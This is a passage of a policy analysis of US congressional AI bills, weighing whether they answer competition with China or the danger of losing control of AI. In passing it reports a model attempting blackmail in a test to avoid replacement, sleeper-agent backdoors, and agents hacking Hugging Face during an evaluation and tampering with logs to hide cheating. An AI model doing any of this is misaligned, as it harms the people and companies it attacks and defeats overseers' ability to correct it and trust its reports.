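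The mission is also less durable than the program the Commission wanted, because it rests on an order that a later president could revoke. Companies have no multiyear promise of federal purchases to borrow against, and the order does not give AI equipment a DX rating.

In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations to work on the mission, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The evaluation bill would require the department to test those companies' most powerful models for loss of control while relying on them for its own flagship project. The bill has no conflict-of-interest rule for the department, although Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework had one for its oversight body.

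## Meet both threats in one law

Some members of Congress have tried to deal with Chinese competition and dangerous AI together, unlike Hawley, who put the two concerns into separate bills, and the Commission, which wanted a race without safety rules. Five senators made an early attempt in December 2024, a month after the Commission's report.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, led the group. Their Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or specialized in fields such as biology or hacking. Hawley and Blumenthal used the same 10^26 threshold nine months later.

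The office would design a test that developers would run themselves before releasing a model. A press release from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, calls it a "take-home test". Developers would send in their results, and the office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. If a developer had not done enough to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, the office could prohibit the release. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years.

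The evaluation bill gives officials no such power over a release, but its fines are tougher. Hawley and Blumenthal set a minimum of $1 million a day, which was the maximum in Romney and Reed's bill.

The test would measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. Suppose 5 in 100 biology students can plan a working attack with textbooks and a search engine, and 40 in 100 can with a new model. The model adds 35 percentage points. But the bill's baseline is what a person can do without a *covered* model, so it includes help from models just under the threshold. If those smaller models improve until 35 in 100 students succeed with them, the new model adds only 5 points. The new model would look much safer on the test, although just as many students could plan an attack with it.

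The bill does not cover loss of control, and it forbids the office to require tests for any risks except the five it lists. A model that hid its abilities or disabled its off switch could therefore pass if it could not help with weapons or hacking. The office would study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years, but the first study would not be due until three years after enactment. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, an announcement by a group that supported the bill, claimed that the bill would guard against "misuse and misalignment", but it would guard only against misuse.

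The word "dominance" appears only in the bill's title, and the text never mentions China. The closest it comes is a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, that the government should address extreme risks while ensuring that American industry can keep an advantage over foreign adversaries. According to the senators' press release, the office's mission would include keeping the industry "dominant over our foreign adversaries", but the bill's list of the office's purposes includes no such goal.

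Concern about competition influenced the bill's design, mostly by limiting what the office could do. It explains the short list of risks and probably the 90-day deadline. The press release also promises a "presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase but has much the same effect, because a developer that has run the test and notified the office may release its model unless the office prohibits it.

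Two other provisions would protect American technology from rivals. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to identify their foreign customers and find out where they would use the product, and developers would have to secure their model weights against theft. Both provisions would also help keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so a senator who wasn't concerned about competition with China could still support them.

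Developers of any nationality would have to take the test if their models were "accessible to users in the United States". A large enough DeepSeek model would therefore need the same review as an OpenAI model, although an American court would have little power over a company in Hangzhou that had already put the model's weights online. The wording is also odd, because developers are supposed to test a model before its release, when nobody outside the company can use it. The senators presumably meant models that Americans would be able to use after release.

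The bill leaves out the danger that AI might act on its own. In the bill's defense, officials in 2024 knew much more about testing for help with weapons than about testing for scheming, and a narrow bill stood a better chance of passing. Romney called it "a starting point for discussion". That defense looks weaker after the Hugging Face break-in. A cyber test might have shown that OpenAI's model was able to break into another company, but not that it would do so during an evaluation. Read literally, the bill also would not have covered the model, because it was unreleased.

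AGORA lists the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* as defunct. The bill lapsed when the old Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 15 days after it was introduced. Romney left the Senate the same day.

### The China committee discusses loss of control

In June 2025 the House Select Committee on China announced a hearing on how the United States could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI (*Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge*, 2025). The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened it by describing a new Cold War. But according to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), four of the 16 members present, two Democrats and two Republicans, raised the possibility that people might lose control of AI.

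Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control." He then warned that China wanted to dominate AGI, which would "surveil and suppress us at every turn." These dangers differ because nobody controls the machines in *The Matrix*, whereas a government that uses AGI to spy on people still controls it. Krishnamoorthi concluded that nobody should release an AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe."

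Krishnamoorthi had a separate bill for each danger. The No Adversarial AI Act, which he and Moolenaar introduced that day, would ban the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. He mainly argued that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, which is true of its app but not of a copy of the model running on an agency's own computers. Because the ban is based on where a model comes from, it would exclude a safe Chinese model and do nothing about an unsafe American one.

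Krishnamoorthi was still working on his other proposal, the AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. This would be difficult to turn into a statute because researchers have no agreed test for alignment with human values. A court also cannot fine or imprison a model, so the law would have to hold a developer or an operator responsible for what the model did. The bill does not appear to have been introduced by early December 2026. By then Krishnamoorthi had given up his post on the committee to Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, whom Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) identifies as the ranking member.

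Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the United States was in two races. In the first, it competes with China for commercial and military advantage, using AI as a tool. The second is the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems whoever built them. He wanted to win the first race through export controls, deregulation and faster adoption. For superintelligence, he urged Congress to set up a classified program to measure "loss of control risk and weaponization risk", and to consider narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

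Three months later, Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill proposed classified tests for both of the risks Beall described. The resemblance is close but does not prove that they took the idea from him.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, connected the threats differently. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because developers also had to get safety right. He told members that Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, had tried to blackmail an executive in a test after learning that he planned to replace it, and that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China," he said. He recommended stronger export controls on chips, more federal capacity to test models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies.

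Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether the blackmail test should worry him. Clark told him not to worry, since American companies look for such behavior and publish what they find. He was more concerned about Chinese models, which might contain backdoors known as "sleeper agents". Checking one model for them would take an Anthropic team about a month. Dunn said he was not sure he felt much better.

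Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research and solves problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control", and what line China must not be allowed to cross. Beall answered that nobody should build an AGI that could "take control of its own destiny" and build its successors. Moran agreed, then repeated that America had to win the race. A year later he was a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

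Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. This question best fits the shared-threat framing. She also asked whether China or Russia might lose control of its own systems, with worldwide consequences. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers.

thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quoted a verdict that this was "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", but complained of "way too much obsession with 'beat China'". Both judgments seem fair. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project and thought that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else. He did not ask whether that country would be able to control it.

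Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, raised the main objection to Clark's approach, that safety and speed conflict. Clark replied that seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars. The comparison works for reliability, which customers notice and pay for, but less well for loss of control, because many of the victims would never have bought the product. Clark gave Moran a better answer, that a company would not want an AI that occasionally tries blackmail to design the next AI, so a country that neglected safety could lose the race as well.

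Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, agreed with Johnson that too much attention to safety could slow the country down. He suspected that nobody in China was having "a parallel conversation" about the risks, though the Politburo's April 2023 statement had mentioned those risks.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further in September 2026. They proposed an outright ban on superintelligence, so that nobody could win Beall's second race. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban.

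Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the definition required AI to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to their press release as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity.

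The early wording would have outlawed AGI that merely equaled people, and might have outlawed some models already on sale. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the original definition would have banned Astra, but his claim alone would not settle whether the later definition would ban it.

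Another problem with a ban on *developing* superintelligence is that nobody can test a system before it exists. Sanders and Casar would therefore also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Officials can test for these while a model is still in training. But testers have already found models hiding their motives, so a strict reading of "deceive" could make some existing models illegal.

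Other advanced development would stop until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. The sponsors set no deadline, so the pause could last indefinitely if the department worked slowly or Congress refused to fund it. After the pause, developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing a model. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

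People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Export controls are also the standard tool of people who want to beat China, as in Hawley's decoupling bill, which aims to deny China technology that Americans would keep developing. Sanders and Casar would use them to keep other countries from getting the means to build something that Americans could not build either.

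This difference should affect who gets the chips. An export control meant to preserve an American lead can exempt allies and has to last as long as the rivalry. If the aim is to stop superintelligence, the control should also apply to British or Emirati projects, and the government could relax it for China if China accepted a ban that inspectors could verify. Sanders had used a test of this kind in a March 2026 bill to halt data center construction (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would also restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws against AI's existential risks, including American allies.

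Critics of the ban argue that the United States would slow down while China carried on. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The comparison only partly supports him, because Reagan had something to trade. He put new missiles into Europe in 1983 and agreed to remove them in the 1987 treaty. Sanders would stop first and negotiate afterward, but he would keep some leverage, because American companies would still have their chips, engineers and existing models, and Congress could let them resume if China refused a deal. The 1987 treaty also relied on inspectors at missile sites, and an AI treaty would need something similar at data centers.

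Some people who share the sponsors' fears still think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable deal. A few employees of AI companies endorsed the ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

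### Talks with Beijing

Congress can tell a president to seek an agreement with China, but the president has to conduct the negotiations. In early September 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent talks with China to set up safety guardrails and testing regimes, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Khanna wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

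They got part of what they asked for. After Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced on 25 September that the two governments would open a channel for AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The announcement included neither the inspections Khanna wanted nor Van Hollen's testing regimes.

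The incident channel could still be useful. If the decoupling bill became law, an American laboratory afraid to warn a Chinese developer directly could tell American officials, who could pass the warning to Beijing.

Rivals can benefit from a means of communication long before they agree on limits, though a skeptic would object that talks bind nobody and let China look responsible while it catches up. Trump showed little interest in restraint. Three days before the announcement, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to stay ahead of China. But Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting strategic weapons, because the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages traveled.

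The proposals require very different things of China.

| Proposal | What China or its companies would have to do | If they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Test large models offered to Americans; identify themselves when buying advanced chips or cloud computing | The office could prohibit the models, but would struggle to enforce this abroad |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Nothing | Federal agencies would avoid Chinese models anyway |
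| Beall's narrow talks | Discuss verifiable limits if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent | Both countries would go on racing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Give up superintelligence | The American ban would remain, with export controls to slow China down |
| US–China dialogue | Talk, and report incidents | The channel would go unused |

Sanders and Casar depend most on China's cooperation, because their aim fails if anyone builds superintelligence. Export controls might delay a Chinese project for some years, but China is developing its own chips, and a delay is not the permanent worldwide ban they want. Romney and Reed's bill depended on China much less, because it could have kept American models from helping terrorists build weapons even if Beijing had ignored it.

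## Which threat explains which provision

Romney and Reed, and later Sanders and Casar, tried to cover both threats in a single bill. Hawley introduced a separate bill for each threat, judging by the titles. The wording of the bills and of the Commission's recommendation separates the two threats less clearly.

| | Evaluation bill | Decoupling bill | The Commission's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
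| Whom the text names | Humanity, American citizens, foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organizations; no country except the United States | The People's Republic of China, its Communist Party and its army | No rival country; the goal is "U.S. AGI leadership" |
| What triggers it | More than 10^26 operations in training | A Chinese origin, destination or research partner | A decision by Congress to fund the program |
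| Who has duties | Developers of covered systems; the Energy Department | Anyone who trades in AI technology with China; "United States persons" who do research or invest | Congress, the executive branch, the secretary of defense |
| Who faces punishment | Developers that do not take part, or that deploy without taking part | Traders, researchers, universities, companies and investors | Nobody |
| Where information goes | From developers to the department, then to Congress and back to developers | Neither to China nor from it | Not mentioned |
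| Other countries | Foreign adversaries might weaponize a system; no mention of trade or cooperation | Bans on trade and joint research with China, including reexports through third countries | A race with an unnamed opponent |

Only Hawley's decoupling bill names China. The evaluation bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, covers China through the term "foreign adversary", which refers to a Commerce Department list that also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the department took China off that list, China would no longer be a foreign adversary under the bill, even if Congress left the text unchanged. The commissioners' recommendation doesn't name China either, though their chapter is about competition with it.

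The evaluation bill refers to harm or risk to humanity four times: in the definitions of superintelligence and loss of control, in one of the program's tasks, and in the required contents of the plan for Congress. The decoupling bill, also as introduced in the U.S. Senate, never mentions loss of control. Its definition of "control" comes from the rules on foreign investment and concerns who runs a company. It mentions systems that work "without significant human oversight" only as one description of AI.

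The difference between the bills is clearest in what triggers them. The decoupling bill covers Chinese systems regardless of how powerful they are, so it would apply to a Chinese chess program but not to a British superintelligence. The evaluation bill applies regardless of who built the system.

### Applying one test to the clauses

We can compare each provision with what two hypothetical drafters would have written. One fears AI only because of China, and the other sees AI as a threat to every country, whichever is ahead. If only one of them would have written the provision, that drafter's fear probably explains it. If both would have, the provision is little evidence for either explanation, and if neither would have, there must be some other reason for it.

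The evaluation bill's weaponization clause covers only adversaries of the U.S. government, including foreign terrorist organizations. The shared-threat author would also worry about weapons, but would have no reason to exclude a lone American who had no quarrel with the government but wanted to start a pandemic. The rivalry author would want the clause, but would not need it to mention terrorists, who are not competing to build the best models. Ordinary concern for national security explains the wording better than either threat does. The bill also requires the department to analyze "weaponization potential" in its plan for Congress. That requirement does not mention adversaries, and either author could have written it.

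Both authors would keep some tests secret, because developers can train their models on published test questions and a recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in anyone's hands. They would disagree about keeping the results secret. If a test revealed a new way for models to escape, the shared-threat author would want to warn developers everywhere, but officials cannot easily share a classified finding with allies, let alone with China. Even sharing it with the company that built the model might be hard. If the department classified its report, only employees with security clearances could read it, and foreign citizens, who do much of the AI research at American companies, can rarely get a clearance.

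The bill also classifies the independent third-party assessments, even though they are supposed to "maintain transparency". Competition with China explains secrecy this broad better than loss of control does. But the secrecy is weak evidence of the sponsors' motives, because the Energy Department routinely classifies its weapons work, and Mark Beall, who warned the House China committee about both threats, also wanted a classified program.

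The nationalization clause is easier to attribute to one threat. The department would develop options, including nationalization, "for preventing or managing the development of artificial superintelligence". Rivalry with China could explain "nationalization" and "managing", because a government that wants to win a race may decide to run the project itself. But it would not explain "preventing", since the commissioners, who saw AGI as a prize, proposed no way of stopping an American company from building it. The task listed just before this one is to help Congress determine whether AI systems could exceed human control or pose existential threats to humanity. Only the shared threat from AI itself explains why the two tasks appear together.

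Neither loss of control nor competition with China explains the clause on "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". "Economic competition" probably means competition among companies and employers at home rather than with China, since the bill later refers to "economic competition (including in labor markets)". If an American model that stayed under human control put a million clerks out of work, it would not endanger humanity and might even help the United States against China, but the job losses would be the kind of harm this clause describes.

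Nearly everything in the decoupling bill suggests that it was written to address rivalry with China rather than the shared threat of losing control of AI. A bill addressing the shared threat might also ban chip exports to slow Chinese developers, but it would try to slow developers in other countries too, and it would exempt warnings and safety research. An import ban would do little against that threat, since a dangerous Chinese model is just as dangerous when people run it in Brazil. The investment ban also covers AI companies "implicated in human rights abuses" even if they do nothing for China's military, which neither threat requires.

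The Commission's recommendation needs no such analysis, because both of its measures, the contracts and the priority rating, serve the race.

### Hawley's reasons

The test shows which fears fit a bill's text, but the sponsor may have had other reasons or may have let someone else write part of it. Hawley has talked much more about technology companies than about either threat. Reason (2023) described him as pushing for more government scrutiny of AI and social media companies, which he presented as a way to give individual Americans the power to hold those companies accountable.

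About three weeks before he introduced the evaluation bill, Senator Hawley spoke at the National Conservatism Conference. According to his office's *ICYMI* (2025), he argued that AI was entrenching the power of people "who are already the most powerful in the world" and threatening "the common man's liberty". He cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He wanted the protection of children to be the "lodestar" for guardrails.

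Hawley (2026), in *Hawley Op-Ed*, returned to these themes in June. He called AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill" and discussed jobs, data centers and safety, by which he meant protecting children from chatbots. He wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI was "your child's bedroom", not the battlefield. He mentioned neither China nor the possibility of a model escaping its developers. The people he feared were executives, although the title, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, sounds like a warning about loss of control. Borrowing from C.S. Lewis, he described the final stake as "the conquest of some men by other men".

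Distrust of large companies explains a good deal of the evaluation bill. The bill makes companies hand over code and weights on request, with a minimum fine and no maximum, and a senator who believed what they said about their products would not demand this. Distrust also explains part of the decoupling bill, since Hawley blamed Microsoft for helping China. It helps explain why he sponsored the evaluation bill when, as Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported, the White House was warning that regulation could hurt American competition with China. But distrust alone does not explain the evaluation bill's clauses about scheming, self-replication and threats to humanity.

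Concern for workers explains less of the bill, though it accounts for the labor-market clause, and Hawley listed "labor protections" among his reasons for the bill. If jobs had been his main concern, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have been a strange choice, because a much smaller and cheaper model can replace a clerk just as well. He also had a separate bill on AI's effect on jobs, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act.

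DeepSeek's release of R1 clearly prompted the decoupling bill, which Hawley introduced nine days later. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents cannot explain why the evaluation bill covers loss of control, because Hawley introduced that bill almost ten months before the break-in. But later events changed how he and Blumenthal argued for it. Neither senator's statement in 2025 mentioned loss of control. In September 2026, according to Solender, they wrote to congressional leaders that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do.

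Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI a few days earlier. The Washington Examiner linked it to a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (*Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*). That researcher, Jacob Coxon, had announced his resignation two days before (Scripps News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). At Hawley's hearing that month, METR's Chris Painter testified that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). That behavior fits the definition of scheming that the two senators had proposed a year before.

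Hawley may also have had his career in mind. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) called him a potential 2028 presidential contender who was betting that children's safety, fear of job losses and rising costs would turn Republicans against the technology companies. That could help explain his speeches, but it explains the clause on blind model evaluations less well, because Axios doesn't list loss of control among those issues and the clause would win him few votes in Missouri.

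On 30 September he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. That is compatible with the evaluation bill, because a person who doesn't know has a good reason to order tests. But he also complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk. He said that executives who warned of catastrophe were also seeking an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules, so he treated their warnings partly as a company tactic. Distrust of the companies is the most constant of his stated motives. The bill's "humanity" clauses go further than any view he expressed as his own in these statements.

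### Blumenthal's reasons

Blumenthal has mostly argued as a consumer advocate. His statement on the evaluation bill was about unsafe products. Two months earlier, he and Hawley had proposed letting people sue companies that misuse their data. According to Hawley's office, Blumenthal said then that consumers needed their own legal tools, "not relying on government enforcement alone".

He also argues repeatedly that voluntary promises don't work. At the September hearing he dismissed the "morally binding" accord that AI executives had just signed at the White House, because companies could choose to stop being "morally bound", Krishnan reported. This is a reason to require testing whichever threat one fears.

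At the same hearing, Blumenthal urged support for the evaluation bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley, the bill's lead sponsor and the chairman of the hearing, focused instead on his upcoming liability bill. Blumenthal never cosponsored the decoupling bill, though the framework he announced with Hawley in 2023 called for export controls on China.

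### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The liability bill that Hawley and Murphy announced in October 2026 would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's summary, it would cover developers that had reason to know of the danger and neglected safeguards, as well as operators who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group. Murphy said the heads of AI companies could face prison.

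People can already sue over such attacks. According to Liu, an advocacy group sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in, under the state's computer-access law, seeking an order to bar the company's agents from other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Criminal cases are harder because prosecutors must often prove intent, a standard lawmakers wrote with human defendants in mind. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that Congress should consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

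Hawley's slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", describes strict liability, but his bill stops short of that. A developer whose agent crashed a hospital's computers despite reasonable safeguards would apparently owe nothing under it. Such a developer might try to use contracts to pass the cost of other claims on to its customers, though a contract cannot transfer a prison sentence. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

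The bill largely continues Hawley's earlier approach to AI. In 2025, he and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed classifying AI systems as products so that people could bring product-liability claims, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In 2026, the harm being addressed shifted from chatbots that hurt children to agents that hack.

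Neither imaginary author would have started with liability. The rivalry author would not want to give American companies a new reason to fear prosecution. The shared-threat author would welcome the pressure to be careful but would not depend on it, since a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth and nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Hawley, however, can support liability without deciding whether AI threatens humanity, because the bill works the same way if agents are merely faulty products.

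It would work better alongside the evaluation bill. If the Energy Department gave a developer a report showing that the developer's model could break into other companies' systems, the developer could hardly claim that it had no reason to know. It also couldn't protect itself by not testing the model, because testing would be compulsory. The main obstacle would again be secrecy, since prosecutors have difficulty using classified evidence in open court.

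### If both Hawley bills were law

The evaluation bill and the decoupling bill would help each other in some ways. Under the evaluation bill, the department would only measure the risk of a foreign adversary weaponizing an American model. The decoupling bill would address that risk in China's case by banning exports of the model and of the cloud services that run it. It would also prevent an American developer from escaping testing by moving its research to Shanghai.

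The decoupling bill would also discourage developers from publishing a model's weights, because a download in China could count as an export. The evaluation bill permits publication even after bad test results. Discouraging publication also makes sense on the shared-threat view, because nobody can recall published weights.

The two bills would conflict when the department tried to test a Chinese model. If DeepSeek trained a model above the threshold and wanted to offer it to Americans, the evaluation bill would require it to hand over the weights on request, while the decoupling bill would forbid importing them, whatever the tests found. If Congress enacted both bills on the same day and the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have another 90 days to collect Chinese models before the import ban began. After that, it would need a special license or have to rely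 on copies it already had, so American officials would know least about Chinese models, the ones that most worried Hawley in January 2025.

The provisions could also conflict at the national laboratories. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the Energy Department. If the university forfeited its federal contracts over a joint paper with Tsinghua, it could also lose the laboratory and any testing the department had assigned there. A court would probably look for a way to avoid this, but the bill provides none.

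Hawley can think both that China is an adversary and that AI may be hard to control without contradicting himself. His view of the companies also connects the bills fairly well. He argues that they help China for profit, release untested products at home and avoid paying for the damage. He would forbid that help, have the government inspect the products, and make the companies liable.

This account fails in two places. The evaluation bill treats some AI failures as dangers to humanity. If so, a failure at a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans too, but the decoupling bill could punish an American for warning that laboratory. If Hawley replied that he has never claimed to know whether the danger is real, he would have even less reason to outlaw the research that might settle the question.

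The import ban is also hard to reconcile with his dislike of corporate power. Free Chinese models give American businesses an alternative to paying OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Banning new ones would leave those three companies with fewer competitors, and the evaluation bill lists erosion of economic competition among the harms the department would test for.

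## Which provisions entered the annual defense bills

Neither of the bills Hawley introduced in 2025 left committee. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, Congress has put most of the AI law it passes into the annual defense act, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many of which push the armed forces to use more AI. A few deal with China and one with AGI.

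### A Pentagon committee on AGI

Section 1535 of the act required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), puts 13 senior officials on the committee, including the deputy chiefs of the military services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The section reserves no seat for an AI developer or an independent safety researcher.

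The committee's main job is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. To do this, it must forecast how agents, new chip designs and other technologies might lead to AGI, and analyze how such systems would change military operations. It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and develop ways to defend against their use of it.

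As part of its work, the committee must propose guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place "to the extent practical", and must consider whether people could override an AI system by technical or other means. It is supposed to plan for problems such as a targeting agent that ignores an officer's order to stop. The section covers only the military's own systems, so it would not apply to an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test. The words "to the extent practical" also let the Pentagon decide that a human override would be too slow, for instance in missile defense.

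The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. Kraus notes that an earlier version described AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Without a definition, committee members could disagree about whether they are planning for the distant future or for a model already on sale.

The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report open to the public. The committee expires at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. By 30 June 2026 they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met. The Pentagon does not have to announce either, so the lack of public signs is weak evidence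 that neither had happened. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to brief Senate staff on the committee within 60 days, emphasizing competition with China.

The steering committee seems to have started as a separate proposal. A Senate bill on Congress.wiki has the same reporting date, the same sunset and much of the same wording. If so, the proposal moved from a standalone bill into the annual defense bill, which the evaluation bill has not done. It was also easier to include because it only requires officials to plan, and neither funds the race to AGI that the Commission wanted nor slows anyone down.

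### Investment in China and the ban on DeepSeek

The fiscal 2026 act includes the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which limits American investment in sensitive technologies in China and other "countries of concern". These technologies include AI, semiconductors and high-performance computing.

President Biden had ordered similar limits in 2023, using emergency powers. Under the resulting Treasury rules, an American fund investing in a Chinese AI developer must check how much compute went into the developer's systems and what the systems are for. Depending on these facts, the investment is allowed, allowed if the fund notifies the Treasury, or prohibited. The COINS Act gives the Treasury clear authority from Congress to run and revise this program, so it no longer depends on a president's order. Kraus reports that the act authorizes $150 million a year for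 two years, about nine times the annual amount the Treasury had requested in early 2024. Congress still has to appropriate the money.

The COINS Act is the part of the new law that most resembles Hawley's decoupling bill, which would also restrict investment in certain Chinese AI companies. But the Treasury's rules apply to new transactions, while Hawley's bill would make investors sell what they already own. His bill would also ban importing Chinese AI and doing research with Chinese universities, which the COINS Act does not.

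Two other sections restrict DeepSeek. Section 1532 covers the Defense Department and applies to all of DeepSeek's models, as well as those of companies linked to its funder, the hedge fund High-Flyer. It also requires the secretary to consider issuing guidance against AI from other companies in adversary countries, but not to issue it. Section 6604 is narrower and keeps DeepSeek's own application off national security systems at the intelligence agencies.

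According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the Pentagon can waive its ban for research, national security analysis and mission-critical work. A military laboratory could therefore get a waiver to test whether a DeepSeek model hides its abilities or contains a backdoor. The decoupling bill has no such exception. The Pentagon ban costs American business almost nothing, because private companies without Pentagon contracts can still use DeepSeek.

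### How the GAIN AI Act fell out

The Senate put Banks's GAIN AI Act into its version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill in October 2025. Under the act, if a Chinese company ordered 10,000 chips while an American startup was still waiting for 2,000, the startup would get its chips first.

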